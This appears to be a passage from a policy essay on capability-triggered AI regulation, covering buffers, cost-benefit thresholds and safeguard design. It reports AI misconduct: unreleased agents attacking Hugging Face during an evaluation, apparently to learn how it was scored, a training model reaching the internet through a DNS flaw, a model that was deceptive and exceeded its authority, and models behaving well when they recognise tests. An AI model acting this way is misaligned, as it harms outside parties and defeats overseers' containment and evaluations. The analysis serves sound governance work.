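Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and both models almost always succeeded on the longest tasks, so the test set was too easy to find their limits. AISI also caps how much text a model may process per task, to keep results comparable over time, so its results understate what recent models can do.

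Later measurements, though of different things, point to continued growth. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America reported. In the same month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly the company's models were improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI itself.

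The technology writer Ramez Naam reads this evidence differently. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he says he thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and he cites economists who attribute much of it to higher spending. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

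### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling may take less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. An eightfold buffer, which would last 12 months at a constant doubling time, then lasts less than 10. By the end of the twelfth month, capability has grown more than 16-fold.

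Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this feedback into steps. Better models do more research work, which increases the total research effort, which produces better models. He considers the first step much stronger than he once did. But he still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow the later steps, so he thinks runaway acceleration is far from inevitable.

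Progress also comes in jumps, but the formula treats it as smooth. If the trigger is 12 hours and the dangerous level is 40, the horizon could rise from 11 hours in one model to 44 in the next, passing both levels between two tests. An updated version of an existing model can also produce a jump. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, and it became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on company networks. A rule that requires only one test per model would miss such a change.

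For some dangers, nobody can estimate a doubling time. A single laboratory trial, like the one by Hong and colleagues, can't show how quickly models are becoming more helpful to beginners. Someone drafting a rule would have to use a growth rate from software or cyber tasks, which could easily be wrong for biology.

### Dangers before public release

A rule whose obligations begin at public release gives no protection while a developer trains, tests and uses a model internally. During that time, thieves can steal the model's weights, and the developer can use the model to build more capable ones. A model that can take actions with tools, called an AI agent, can also do harm itself.

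Developers can use a model internally for months before a rule tied to release applies. METR's assessment covered three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. The Indian Express reports that unreleased models were behind the acceleration METR described. In an informal poll, employees who used the most capable one estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates may be far too high, but the models were clearly in heavy use before release. The commentator thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had not accelerated.

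In July 2026, unreleased agents that OpenAI was testing caused harm outside the company. From 11 to 13 July, they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation had joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the evaluation was scored.

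OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's documented safety and alignment work grew by 77 percent between January and September, and that the growth picked up after its response to the incident.

A rule triggered by the results of that evaluation would also have taken effect too late, because the attack happened during the test. Testers have to contain a model before they know whether it has dangerous capabilities. The containment requirement therefore needs an earlier trigger, such as the amount of training compute or the previous model's test results.

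### What one developer's safeguards can achieve

Even if safeguards are in place on time, they may soon matter less because other developers catch up. Epoch AI estimates that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leading models by about four months. At a 4-month doubling time, open models are about one doubling behind.

Suppose only the leading developer follows the rule, and someone publishes an equally capable open model four months after the developer's model becomes dangerous. If the developer's safeguards start working after two months, they keep the capability from the public for the remaining two. If they take four months, they come too late to keep the capability from anyone. They could still be useful for the developer's next models, which would again be about four months ahead of open models.

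The four-month lag is an average for general ability, and it could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill. A rule that also bound the developers of open models could lengthen the lag. But Karnofsky expects any given capability to become cheaper over time, which brings in more developers and makes it less likely that all of them will follow the same practices.

A buffer gives more time for other preparations. If the rule is triggered 12 months before the leading model becomes dangerous, open models should reach that level about 16 months after the trigger. Governments and companies could use that time to repair vulnerable software or improve the screening of DNA orders. The trigger may therefore be most useful as a warning to outsiders, if the rule requires the developer to tell them.

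### The time needed to pass a law

If no law exists when a model reaches the trigger, legislators have to write one before anyone can enforce the safeguards. An opinion article in Transformer warns that this could take another 24 months. Actual times vary widely. The EU's AI Act took more than four years from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to August 2025, when its duties for general-purpose models began to apply. California's narrower law on frontier developers took about a year, from its introduction in January 2025 to its start in January 2026.

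Adding 24 months of legislation to the 12-month response in the example makes 36 months, or nine doublings at a 4-month doubling time, which raises the buffer from a factor of 8 to a factor of 512. If the dangerous level is 40 hours, legislators would have to begin when models could complete tasks of less than 5 minutes, roughly METR's estimate for GPT-4o. At a 7-month doubling time, they could wait until models could complete tasks of about 70 minutes. The factor of 512 is only a rough estimate, since the doubling time would probably change over three years. But at any plausible growth rate, passing the law in advance removes the largest delay.

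If legislation took two years, open models would also have had the capability for about 20 months by the time it passed. The new law could restrict later models but could not recall weights that had already been published. This is the main argument for legislating before the capability appears.

Legislators don't have to fix every detail in advance. The article in Transformer argues that it is too early to put particular triggers into law, and recommends making companies adopt and follow their own triggered commitments now. Legislators could also write the required response time into the law and let a regulator update the buffer as growth rates change. After AISI's February estimate, for instance, the regulator could have doubled the buffer for cyber capabilities without new legislation.

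### The case for waiting

People who expect gradual progress think there will be time to react. If capability doubled only every 24 months, a 12-month response would need a buffer of 1.4 times, or 2.8 times if legislation took another 24 months. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, progress before 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, for example because of a shortage of data or energy, but it could also continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically.

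The best evidence for a slower pace comes from work inside AI companies. Naam estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close such gaps. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at a 4-month doubling time. Lower current capability therefore delays the danger by a fixed period, but the buffer a rule needs shrinks only if growth is slower.

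The evidence on growth is mixed. Naam finds that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. But OpenAI also reports that from March to October, success rates rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough curve through those figures puts the 50 percent horizon at just under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, which implies a doubling time of about 5 months. Two task lengths are very little data for such an estimate. Models seem much weaker at real research than at benchmarks, but it isn't clear that they are improving much more slowly at research.

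Supporters of waiting could also point to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI identified its agents within about a week of the attack and restricted its work within weeks, though no law required it to. Early, limited incidents like this could warn people before a catastrophe. But OpenAI could respond quickly because it still controlled the models. If someone had stolen or published the weights, a pause at OpenAI would not have stopped the agents.

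## The costs of acting too early and too late

How wide a rule's buffer should be depends partly on how much a false alarm costs compared with a miss.

### When to act

Let *C* be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and let *L* be the net loss from lacking safeguards that were needed, which is the harm they would have averted minus what they would have cost. If *p* is the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, a regulator who requires safeguards faces an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the money is wasted only if the capability is absent. A regulator who waits faces an expected loss of *pL*. Requiring safeguards therefore has the lower expected loss when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

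Suppose *C* is 2 and *L* is 50. The line is then 2/52, or 3.8 percent, so the regulator should require safeguards even when it is 96 percent sure that the model is harmless. If the probability of harm is exactly at the line, 25 of every 26 models that get safeguards don't need them, but the total loss from those 25 is 50 units, the same as from one miss.

The regulator might also have a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of harmless ones. If 10 percent of models are dangerous, then out of 1,000 models the test wrongly clears 20 dangerous ones and correctly clears 810 harmless ones. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is 20 in 830, or 2.4 percent, so the regulator can wait. If 20 percent of models are dangerous, the test clears 40 dangerous models and 720 harmless ones. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises to 5.3 percent, which is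 above the threshold for acting, so passing the test no longer justifies waiting.

| Chance of danger before the test | Expected cost with no safeguards | Expected cost of following the test | Expected cost of safeguards for every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | **0.15** | 0.23 | 1.99 |
| 10% | 5.00 | **1.18** | 1.80 |
| 20% | 10.00 | 2.16 | **1.60** |

The lowest cost in each row is in bold. This test can improve the decision only if the initial chance is between about 0.5 and 15 percent. Below that range, the regulator should wait even after a positive result, and above it, the regulator should act even after a negative one.

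The results change a good deal with other invented numbers:

| *C* | *L* | Line for acting | Highest initial chance at which a clean result justifies waiting | The same, if the test catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 29% | 64% | 88% |
| 10 | 50 | 17% | 47% | 78% |
| 2 | 50 | 3.8% | 15% | 42% |
| 2 | 500 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 6.7% |

For the most severe harms, even a very good test can justify waiting only if the capability already seemed unlikely. Nobody knows *p*, *C* or *L* precisely, but a regulator can use the formula to see which disagreements would change the decision. If every plausible estimate of *p* is high enough to justify acting, the regulator doesn't need to settle on one.

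A developer that applied the formula to its own interests would wait much longer than society should. If it bore all of *C* but only a tenth of *L*, its threshold for acting would rise from 3.8 to 29 percent.

### Waiting for information

The formula leaves out an option that a regulator often has, which is to wait and learn more. Waiting is especially valuable when one of the choices is permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed this argument for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. If you preserve the land now, you can still build on it later, but you can't restore it once you've built. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

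Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. Suppose a developer could publish before a long evaluation ends and gain 3 units of benefit in the meantime. After the evaluation ends, the published model would bring another 20 units if it is harmless and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, which has a 10 percent chance. The expected value of publishing now is 3 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or 11 units. This is positive, so publishing now passes a simple cost-benefit test. But if the developer waits and publishes only if the evaluation shows that the model is harmless, the expected value is 0.9 × 20, or 18 units.

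If the developer waited and learned nothing, it would get only 8 units. The 10-unit difference between waiting with and without the information is the option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in a 1994 book on investment, instead measured the value of being free to postpone a decision, which here is 7 units, the difference between 18 and 11. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that the two concepts are equivalent, although in this example they would give the same number only if waiting did not itself reduce the payoff.

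Fisher explains that in models of option value, postponing a decision is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something and can still act on it. A pause in which nobody runs better tests has no option value, though developers might use it to build safeguards.

### Irreversible costs on both sides

The same reasoning can favour waiting before imposing safeguards. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Permanent damage is a reason to act sooner than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend, while spending that can't be recovered is a reason to act later. For example, a power company that has to install equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless.

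In one version of Pindyck's model, damage rises in proportion to pollution, and none of the policy's cost can be recovered. With a 4 percent discount rate, no expected trend in the cost of pollution and a yearly volatility of 20 percent, the regulator should wait until that cost reaches twice the level at which an ordinary analysis would recommend acting. At 40 percent volatility, the threshold rises to 3.7 times that level. Greater uncertainty therefore justifies a longer wait in this version, but it doesn't include sudden catastrophic damage. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims notes that unrecoverable costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible damage in such models, and re-examines this for environments with a tipping point.

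An AI catastrophe would be irreversible, but a developer that pauses may never regain its lead, and officials may keep a bad rule because repealing it is difficult. Regulators should therefore consider how easily they could withdraw each safeguard. They can lift a temporary ban on publishing weights in a day. Money spent on specialised equipment, such as the fishing fleets the OECD gives as an example, is harder to recover. Stronger computer security falls in between, since the developer can't recover the money but will probably find the security useful even if the rule is withdrawn.

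### Economic models of AI regulation

Some economists have used similar reasoning to estimate how quickly society should adopt AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. There may be a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Society learns by waiting, because the longer it goes without a disaster, the less likely one is ever to happen.

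They conclude that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up only once society is fairly confident that no disaster is coming. In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if it does, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the yearly damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

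Faster growth makes a longer wait worthwhile because the damage grows faster too. The example discounts future costs by 4 percent a year. At that rate, permanent damage that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a total discounted cost of about 71 times its first-year cost (1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026)). At 3.8 percent growth, the multiple is 500. The 60-year figure depends heavily on a growth rate just below the discount rate, so it shouldn't be used as a forecast or a target. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

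On their cautious path, society begins with restrictions and relaxes them as time passes without a disaster. A capability-triggered rule instead begins with few restrictions and tightens them after a worrying test. This makes sense only if tests can give a warning before a disaster. On the other hand, a few safe years are weak evidence about a new model that can do things its predecessors could not.

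In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) disputes the idea that society can learn about harm just by waiting. Arrow and Fisher had also assumed that it can, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. In Gans's model, people discover harm only by using AI, and more use makes discovery more likely.

For example, suppose full adoption brings 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods, and also does 5 units of damage in each if AI is harmful. The second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Without learning, a planner should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below 20 percent. With learning, the model gives these results:

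| Can society reverse adoption? | What the planner should do in the first period |
|---|---|
| Yes | Adopt fully if the chance of harm is below 32 percent |
| No, and the chance of harm is 15 percent | Adopt in 73 percent of possible uses, instead of all of them |
| No, and the chance of harm is 21 percent | Adopt in 47 percent of possible uses, instead of none |

Learning is a reason to adopt a technology faster if adoption is reversible. If it is irreversible, learning makes an optimist more cautious but can persuade a mild pessimist to try the technology on a limited scale. In a magazine article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

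Which model fits better depends on the harm. Testers can study in a laboratory whether an AI model helps beginners grow a virus, but not how millions of students will change their habits once they have AI. Gans uses education and social media as examples of settings where laboratory tests may miss how people adapt. However, learning from use is dangerous when the harm involves a weapon, because the first clear evidence might be an attack.

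### The costs of triggering early

If a rule triggers too early, people have to wait for useful models or get versions with fewer abilities. Delays in medical research or software repair can cause deaths and financial losses, even though nobody will see a single dramatic failure. Legal uncertainty can also discourage people from developing a technology at all. Gans cites a study that found implant patenting fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. A rule with a clear trigger might discourage less development, because developers would know in advance when it applied.

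A careful developer may also fall behind less careful ones. If open models are four months behind and a false alarm stops the leader for six, another developer will probably reach the next dangerous capability first, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The false alarm would then make a later miss more likely. This risk is much smaller if the rule binds all the leading developers, or if the safeguards only restrict who can use the model and let research continue.

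Rules written early can also become outdated as the technology changes. Leicht argues that this happened repeatedly with the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers began by regulating particular uses of AI, and then powerful general-purpose models appeared. They added compute thresholds and duties that apply before release, but developers began to use more computation after training and to release models in frequent small updates. Leicht considers the original duties onerous and confusing under these conditions, and says regulators needed a separate code of practice to adapt them.

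This is a good argument against writing detailed technical requirements too early, but a weaker one against capability triggers. A model that can coach a novice through making a weapon is dangerous whether it gained that ability during training or by reasoning for longer. Koessler and colleagues suggest that setting an acceptable level of risk could help avoid locking in premature safety measures, because developers could then change their methods as the technology changed.

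Finally, people may learn to ignore alarms. In the example where 10 percent of models are dangerous, 53 percent of the test's alarms are false. Suppose developers and officials ignore a quarter of all alarms as a result. The test then leads to safeguards for only 60 percent of dangerous models instead of 80 percent, and the expected cost of relying on it rises from 1.18 to 2.14. Requiring safeguards for every model would have a lower expected cost, 1.80. *C* should therefore include an allowance for lost trust. Officials could preserve some trust by announcing in advance that they expect many false alarms, since a rule that accepts them to avoid one very harmful miss will often look mistaken.

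### The costs of triggering late

The main consequence of triggering a rule too late is harm that the safeguards would have prevented. That harm can continue after someone discovers the delay, because the developer can't recover model weights that it published or that thieves copied in the meantime.

Other parts of the economy may also come to depend on a dangerous design. Gans compares this to nuclear power, where the industry built on designs chosen for military reasons rather than for safety and efficiency. By the time people discover that one kind of AI is harmful, developers may have put so much work into it that switching to a safer kind is very difficult. Governments could make switching easier by funding alternatives before they know which ones they will need.

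A late trigger can also lead to hasty emergency rules. After a disaster, legislators may have only days to decide what to restrict, with poor information and a public that wants immediate action. They might ban many harmless models or focus on the method the attackers used. If the law then proved hard to repeal, acting late would cause some of the main problems of acting early, in addition to the disaster.

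Waiting for clearer effects in the economy would probably not solve this problem. Leicht warns that a new technical approach could raise capabilities suddenly, well before any effect appeared in jobs or growth figures. He also doubts that regulators could predict such a jump by monitoring where developers use their chips, because the same chips can run very different kinds of AI.

### Whether late is always worse

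A policy can do more harm by acting too early than it prevents, even if one miss is worse than one false alarm, because it can produce many false alarms for every miss it prevents. With *C* at 2 and *L* at 50, this happens when there are more than 25 false alarms per prevented miss. People who worry about catastrophe sometimes argue that acting too late is always worse than acting too early. For the most dangerous capabilities, that may well be true of a single miss and a single false alarm, but it doesn't account for how often each occurs.

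| Capability | What a miss could cost | What a false alarm could cost | Is late usually worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on biological weapons | Many deaths, with no quick way to protect people | Restrictions on a small part of biology research | Yes |
| Automating AI research | Less time to prepare for every later danger, and perhaps a loss of control | A halt to valuable work, and perhaps a lost lead | Probably, but both errors are expensive |
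| Finding software flaws | Attacks on systems that nobody has repaired | Defenders lose a tool for making repairs | It depends on who gets access first |
| Helping with fraud | Losses that build up over time | Restrictions on ordinary writing and conversation | Usually not |

These are rough judgements, and the details of a rule could change them. For biological weapons, the case for acting early is strong because *L* is very large and a developer may be able to block dangerous requests without restricting anything else. That case is weaker if an equally capable open model is already available. For software flaws, an early trigger works best if it gives trusted defenders access before everyone else.

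Waiting is more reasonable for slower harms such as fraud. Gans cites research from other fields that found industries developed many ways to reduce risks after concerns about harm emerged. He also notes that investing in ways to cope with harm makes it less important to learn about the harm in advance. In the formula, if better defences cut *L* from 50 to 10, the threshold for acting rises from 3.8 to 17 percent.

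### Graded safeguards

A regulator can require something between full safeguards and none. British nuclear regulators, for example, use two risk thresholds. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Suppose an AI regulator could require light safeguards that cost 0.2 when needless and avert 30 of the 50 units of loss. Full safeguards still cost 2 when needless and avert the whole loss. The expected costs after the test in the earlier example would be:

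| Situation | Chance of danger | No safeguards | Light safeguards | Full safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result, 10% initial chance | 2.4% | 1.20 | **0.68** | 1.95 |
| Clean result, 20% initial chance | 5.3% | 2.63 | **1.24** | 1.89 |
| Alarm, 10% initial chance | 47% | 23.53 | 9.52 | **1.06** |

Light safeguards are the best choice when the chance of danger is between about 0.7 and 8.3 percent. They reduce the harm from false alarms and still give people some protection if a danger is missed. They might include stronger security, a temporary ban on publishing the weights, and access limited to identified users.

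This works only if the light safeguards give a lot of protection relative to their cost. If they cost a tenth as much as full safeguards but also avert only a tenth of the loss, they are not the best choice at any probability. They might also make things worse by giving officials an excuse to postpone the full safeguards.

A regulator can also vary safeguards by use. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest restricting a new technology for a time in the sectors where it could do the most damage, while letting other sectors use it freely. They show that this can be better than no regulation if companies bear only part of the damage they cause. The developer of a general-purpose model could block help with dangerous viruses while still offering help with accounting.

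## Writing the safeguards before the capability exists

The drafter of a capability-triggered rule has to choose safeguards for a model that nobody has built. The rule can require specific measures, such as keeping the model's weights on computers with no internet connection. It can also require a result, such as keeping the weights secure against theft by a criminal hacking group, and leave the method to the developer.

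### Measures and results

A rule that requires a specific measure is easy to check and to budget for, but the drafter has to guess which methods will work years later. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. A developer could obey that rule and still release a model that is easy to jailbreak. A developer that found a better method would break the rule by switching to it.

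A rule that requires a result doesn't go out of date in this way. If attackers invent a new jailbreak, a developer whose model must withstand determined attackers has to respond, even if the drafter didn't foresee it. But to check the result, someone has to attack the protections and judge what a failed attack proves. Until then, the developer may not know whether it has spent enough on them.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that a developer can put safeguards in place without achieving the result they are meant to produce. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, tightened network restrictions and began continuous security testing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 20 September, a model in training still got limited access to the internet through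 a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. An inspector with a checklist might have approved the network isolation the day before, but OpenAI would have breached a rule that no model in training may reach the internet.

A result can also be too vague to enforce. Almost any developer could claim that its model is "safe and secure", which Schuett and colleagues give as an example of a principle. The drafter therefore also has to decide how specific to be, as these examples show:

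| | Broad | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Follow good security practice | Keep the weights on computers with no internet connection |
| Result | The model must be safe and secure | Ten skilled attackers with 200 hours each must fail to get weapons advice |

A rule that requires a specific result usually lasts longer than one that requires a specific measure, and it is easier to enforce than a broad principle. But it is hard to write, because the drafter has to describe the attacker and define failure without knowing the model.

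### From principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin mostly with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers follow them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Requirements should probably become more specific over time. They reason that the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed ones. Close oversight matters because developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Without it, a developer could choose the least burdensome reading of a principle.

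These assumptions also suggest when to move to specific rules. A specific rule is less likely to be a mistake once people understand the danger well, developers have settled on methods that work, and regulators employ people who know those methods. One safeguard may reach that point years before another, and Schuett and colleagues expect the right level of detail to vary between requirements.

They also assume that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. That is less plausible for a start-up with fewer than 30 people, a size Painter describes as enough to reach the frontier of AI research. A small company might prefer a definite list of measures to a principle it needs lawyers to interpret.

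### Protecting the weights

Protecting a model's weights from theft is probably the easiest safeguard to specify years ahead. A thief would copy the weights in much the same way whatever the model can do, so the drafter mainly needs to know who would want to steal them.

RAND's security levels, which have influenced many company policies, correspond to different kinds of attacker. As Painter describes them, the lower levels match ordinary practice in commercial software. Security level 3, or SL3, is strong enough to deter non-state hacking groups, and higher levels are meant to deter states. A rule could therefore require SL3 for a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon, and a higher level for a model that can automate AI research, because a rival government might try to steal such a model.

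Under this approach, the rule specifies which attackers the security must stop, and security experts can update the recommended measures without revising the rule. Detailed guidance is useful because, as Karnofsky notes, strong security requires many practices at once, and a flaw in one can greatly weaken the whole.

The attackers named in the rule may also become more capable. A criminal group with a model that finds software flaws might do what only a state could do when the drafter wrote the rule. "Must resist criminal groups" would then require much stronger security. The stronger requirement protects the public, but it makes the cost harder to predict.

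The highest security levels may be unachievable. Painter reports some debate about whether a company can keep a determined state out at all, or for how long. Even a lower level can be very demanding. Someone told him that meeting the requirements might mean halting a 30-person team's work and moving everyone to security.

### Preventing misuse

To stop users from getting dangerous help, developers can train the model to refuse, use AI to monitor requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Removal is difficult because it has to happen before an expensive training run, developers may not find all the relevant data, and deleting it could make the model worse at ordinary biology. Someone drafting a rule can't know which combination of safeguards will work best for a future model, so it makes sense to require that a red team fail to get the dangerous help.

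The rule then has to specify how hard the red team must try. If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this attacker's chance is below 10 percent, the red team would need about 2,850 failures in a row.

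Real attempts are not independent, because a jailbreak that works once may keep working and its inventor may publish it. A rule could therefore specify the attackers' skill and hours instead of the number of attempts, and require a new test whenever a new kind of jailbreak appears. It could also limit how long a known jailbreak may go unfixed. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for maximum response times like this.

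Monitoring can greatly change the result. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, gets the attacker banned 20 percent of the time, and otherwise has no effect. The attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban is 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 39 percent. Checking users' identities might then be more useful than improving the model's refusals. A developer has a reason to find this out if it is required to achieve a result rather than only to provide refusal training.

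### Loss of control

If the danger is that a model will act against its developer's wishes, nobody can yet say which measures are enough. A red team can imitate a criminal, but it can't easily imitate a model that is more capable than its members and may recognise a test. Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend, and Painter said in 2025 that the alignment arguments needed for a model that automates AI research might not yet be technically possible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Anthropic also had difficulty specifying its higher safety levels.

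Developers may discover which safeguards they need only after something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave employees limited access to a model trained for long tasks and found new failures that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Someone drafting a list of required tests beforehand would probably have missed the same failures.

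Containment is easier to specify than alignment, because developers can test it by asking models to escape. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A failed attempt is useful evidence that the containment holds against those models, but weaker evidence that it would hold against a more capable successor.

A rule can also set time limits for stopping a model. IT Home reports that OpenAI can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a command to stop. But under the procedure Help Net Security described in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that it was a false positive before they were expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour before staff gave the command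 to stop.

### A safety case or a stop

When a drafter can't specify adequate measures or a reliable test of the result, the rule can require the developer to present a convincing safety case or stop. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. Requiring a safety case moves the burden of proof from whoever suspects danger to the developer.

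For example, a developer might claim that continuing a training run for another month poses an acceptable risk. It could support this by arguing that the model is unlikely to escape its test environment, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could then stop it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, so a reviewer can see which part of the argument is weak.

If each of these protections fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. A 1 percent chance of a shared flaw that disables all three would raise the overall risk from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. A model's tendency to behave well whenever it recognises a test could be such a flaw. Reviewers should therefore examine the evidence for independence as carefully as the evidence for each protection.

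On 28 September 2026, OpenAI endorsed a version of this approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. Ideally, OpenAI would like the documentation to be a safety case, but it calls this "an aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can easily become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. For now, it therefore proposes requiring less than a full safety case.

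Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review should work. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Any of the senior reviewers, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument, OpenAI must immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run.

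The dissenting report is a good safeguard against a team that believes its own argument too easily, but the senior reviewers work for a company that loses money when a run stops. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage of a model's training or use. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wasn't sure the September guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would be a huge improvement on existing practice.

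A rule also has to define what "stop" means. After the September escape, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It separately cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and had exceeded its authority. But it hoped to keep training the same underlying model. Cancelling a release doesn't necessarily stop development, so the rule should list which activities must end and what evidence would allow them to resume.

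### Stale, empty or impossible safeguards

Detailed safeguards can become outdated before anyone needs them. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It has since rewritten the framework once and begun to revise it again.

Vague safeguards last longer, but a developer may be able to satisfy the wording without providing much protection. In 2024, Google DeepMind's framework listed possible protections but left the company to decide case by case which ones a given capability required. An outsider would have had difficulty showing that any particular choice broke the policy.

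A safeguard can be so demanding that it amounts to a ban, as when a developer must prove that a model is aligned and nobody knows how to prove it. Some people would welcome this because they think nobody should build a model that they can't show to be safe. But people who accepted the rule as a compromise would have reason to feel misled. The drafter should therefore state which safeguards may be impossible for now, and ban only the activities that those safeguards would have made safe.

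Publishing drafts early gives people time to find these problems. In 2024, Karnofsky imagined companies trying voluntary commitments for a year or two, followed by more emphasis on industry standards and outside audits. Regulators could then adopt whatever had proved practical. OpenAI published its September guidelines to get feedback. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, which might help turn such drafts into common requirements.

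### Revising a rule without escaping it

A rule written for a model whose capabilities are not yet known needs to be open to revision, and company policies generally allow this. METR found that developers may update their policies as they learn more about the risks, and OpenAI plans to update its governance framework as its processes and legal requirements change. Such open wording also lets a company weaken a safeguard, even after a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's 2026 policy change showed that a developer that controls the text of a voluntary commitment can loosen it.

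A stricter revision clause could let a developer strengthen its obligations at any time but weaken them only at scheduled reviews. Once a test showed that a model was inside a threshold's buffer, the developer could no longer weaken the obligations for that threshold. If this restriction began only at the trigger, the developer could weaken the obligations shortly before a model reached it.

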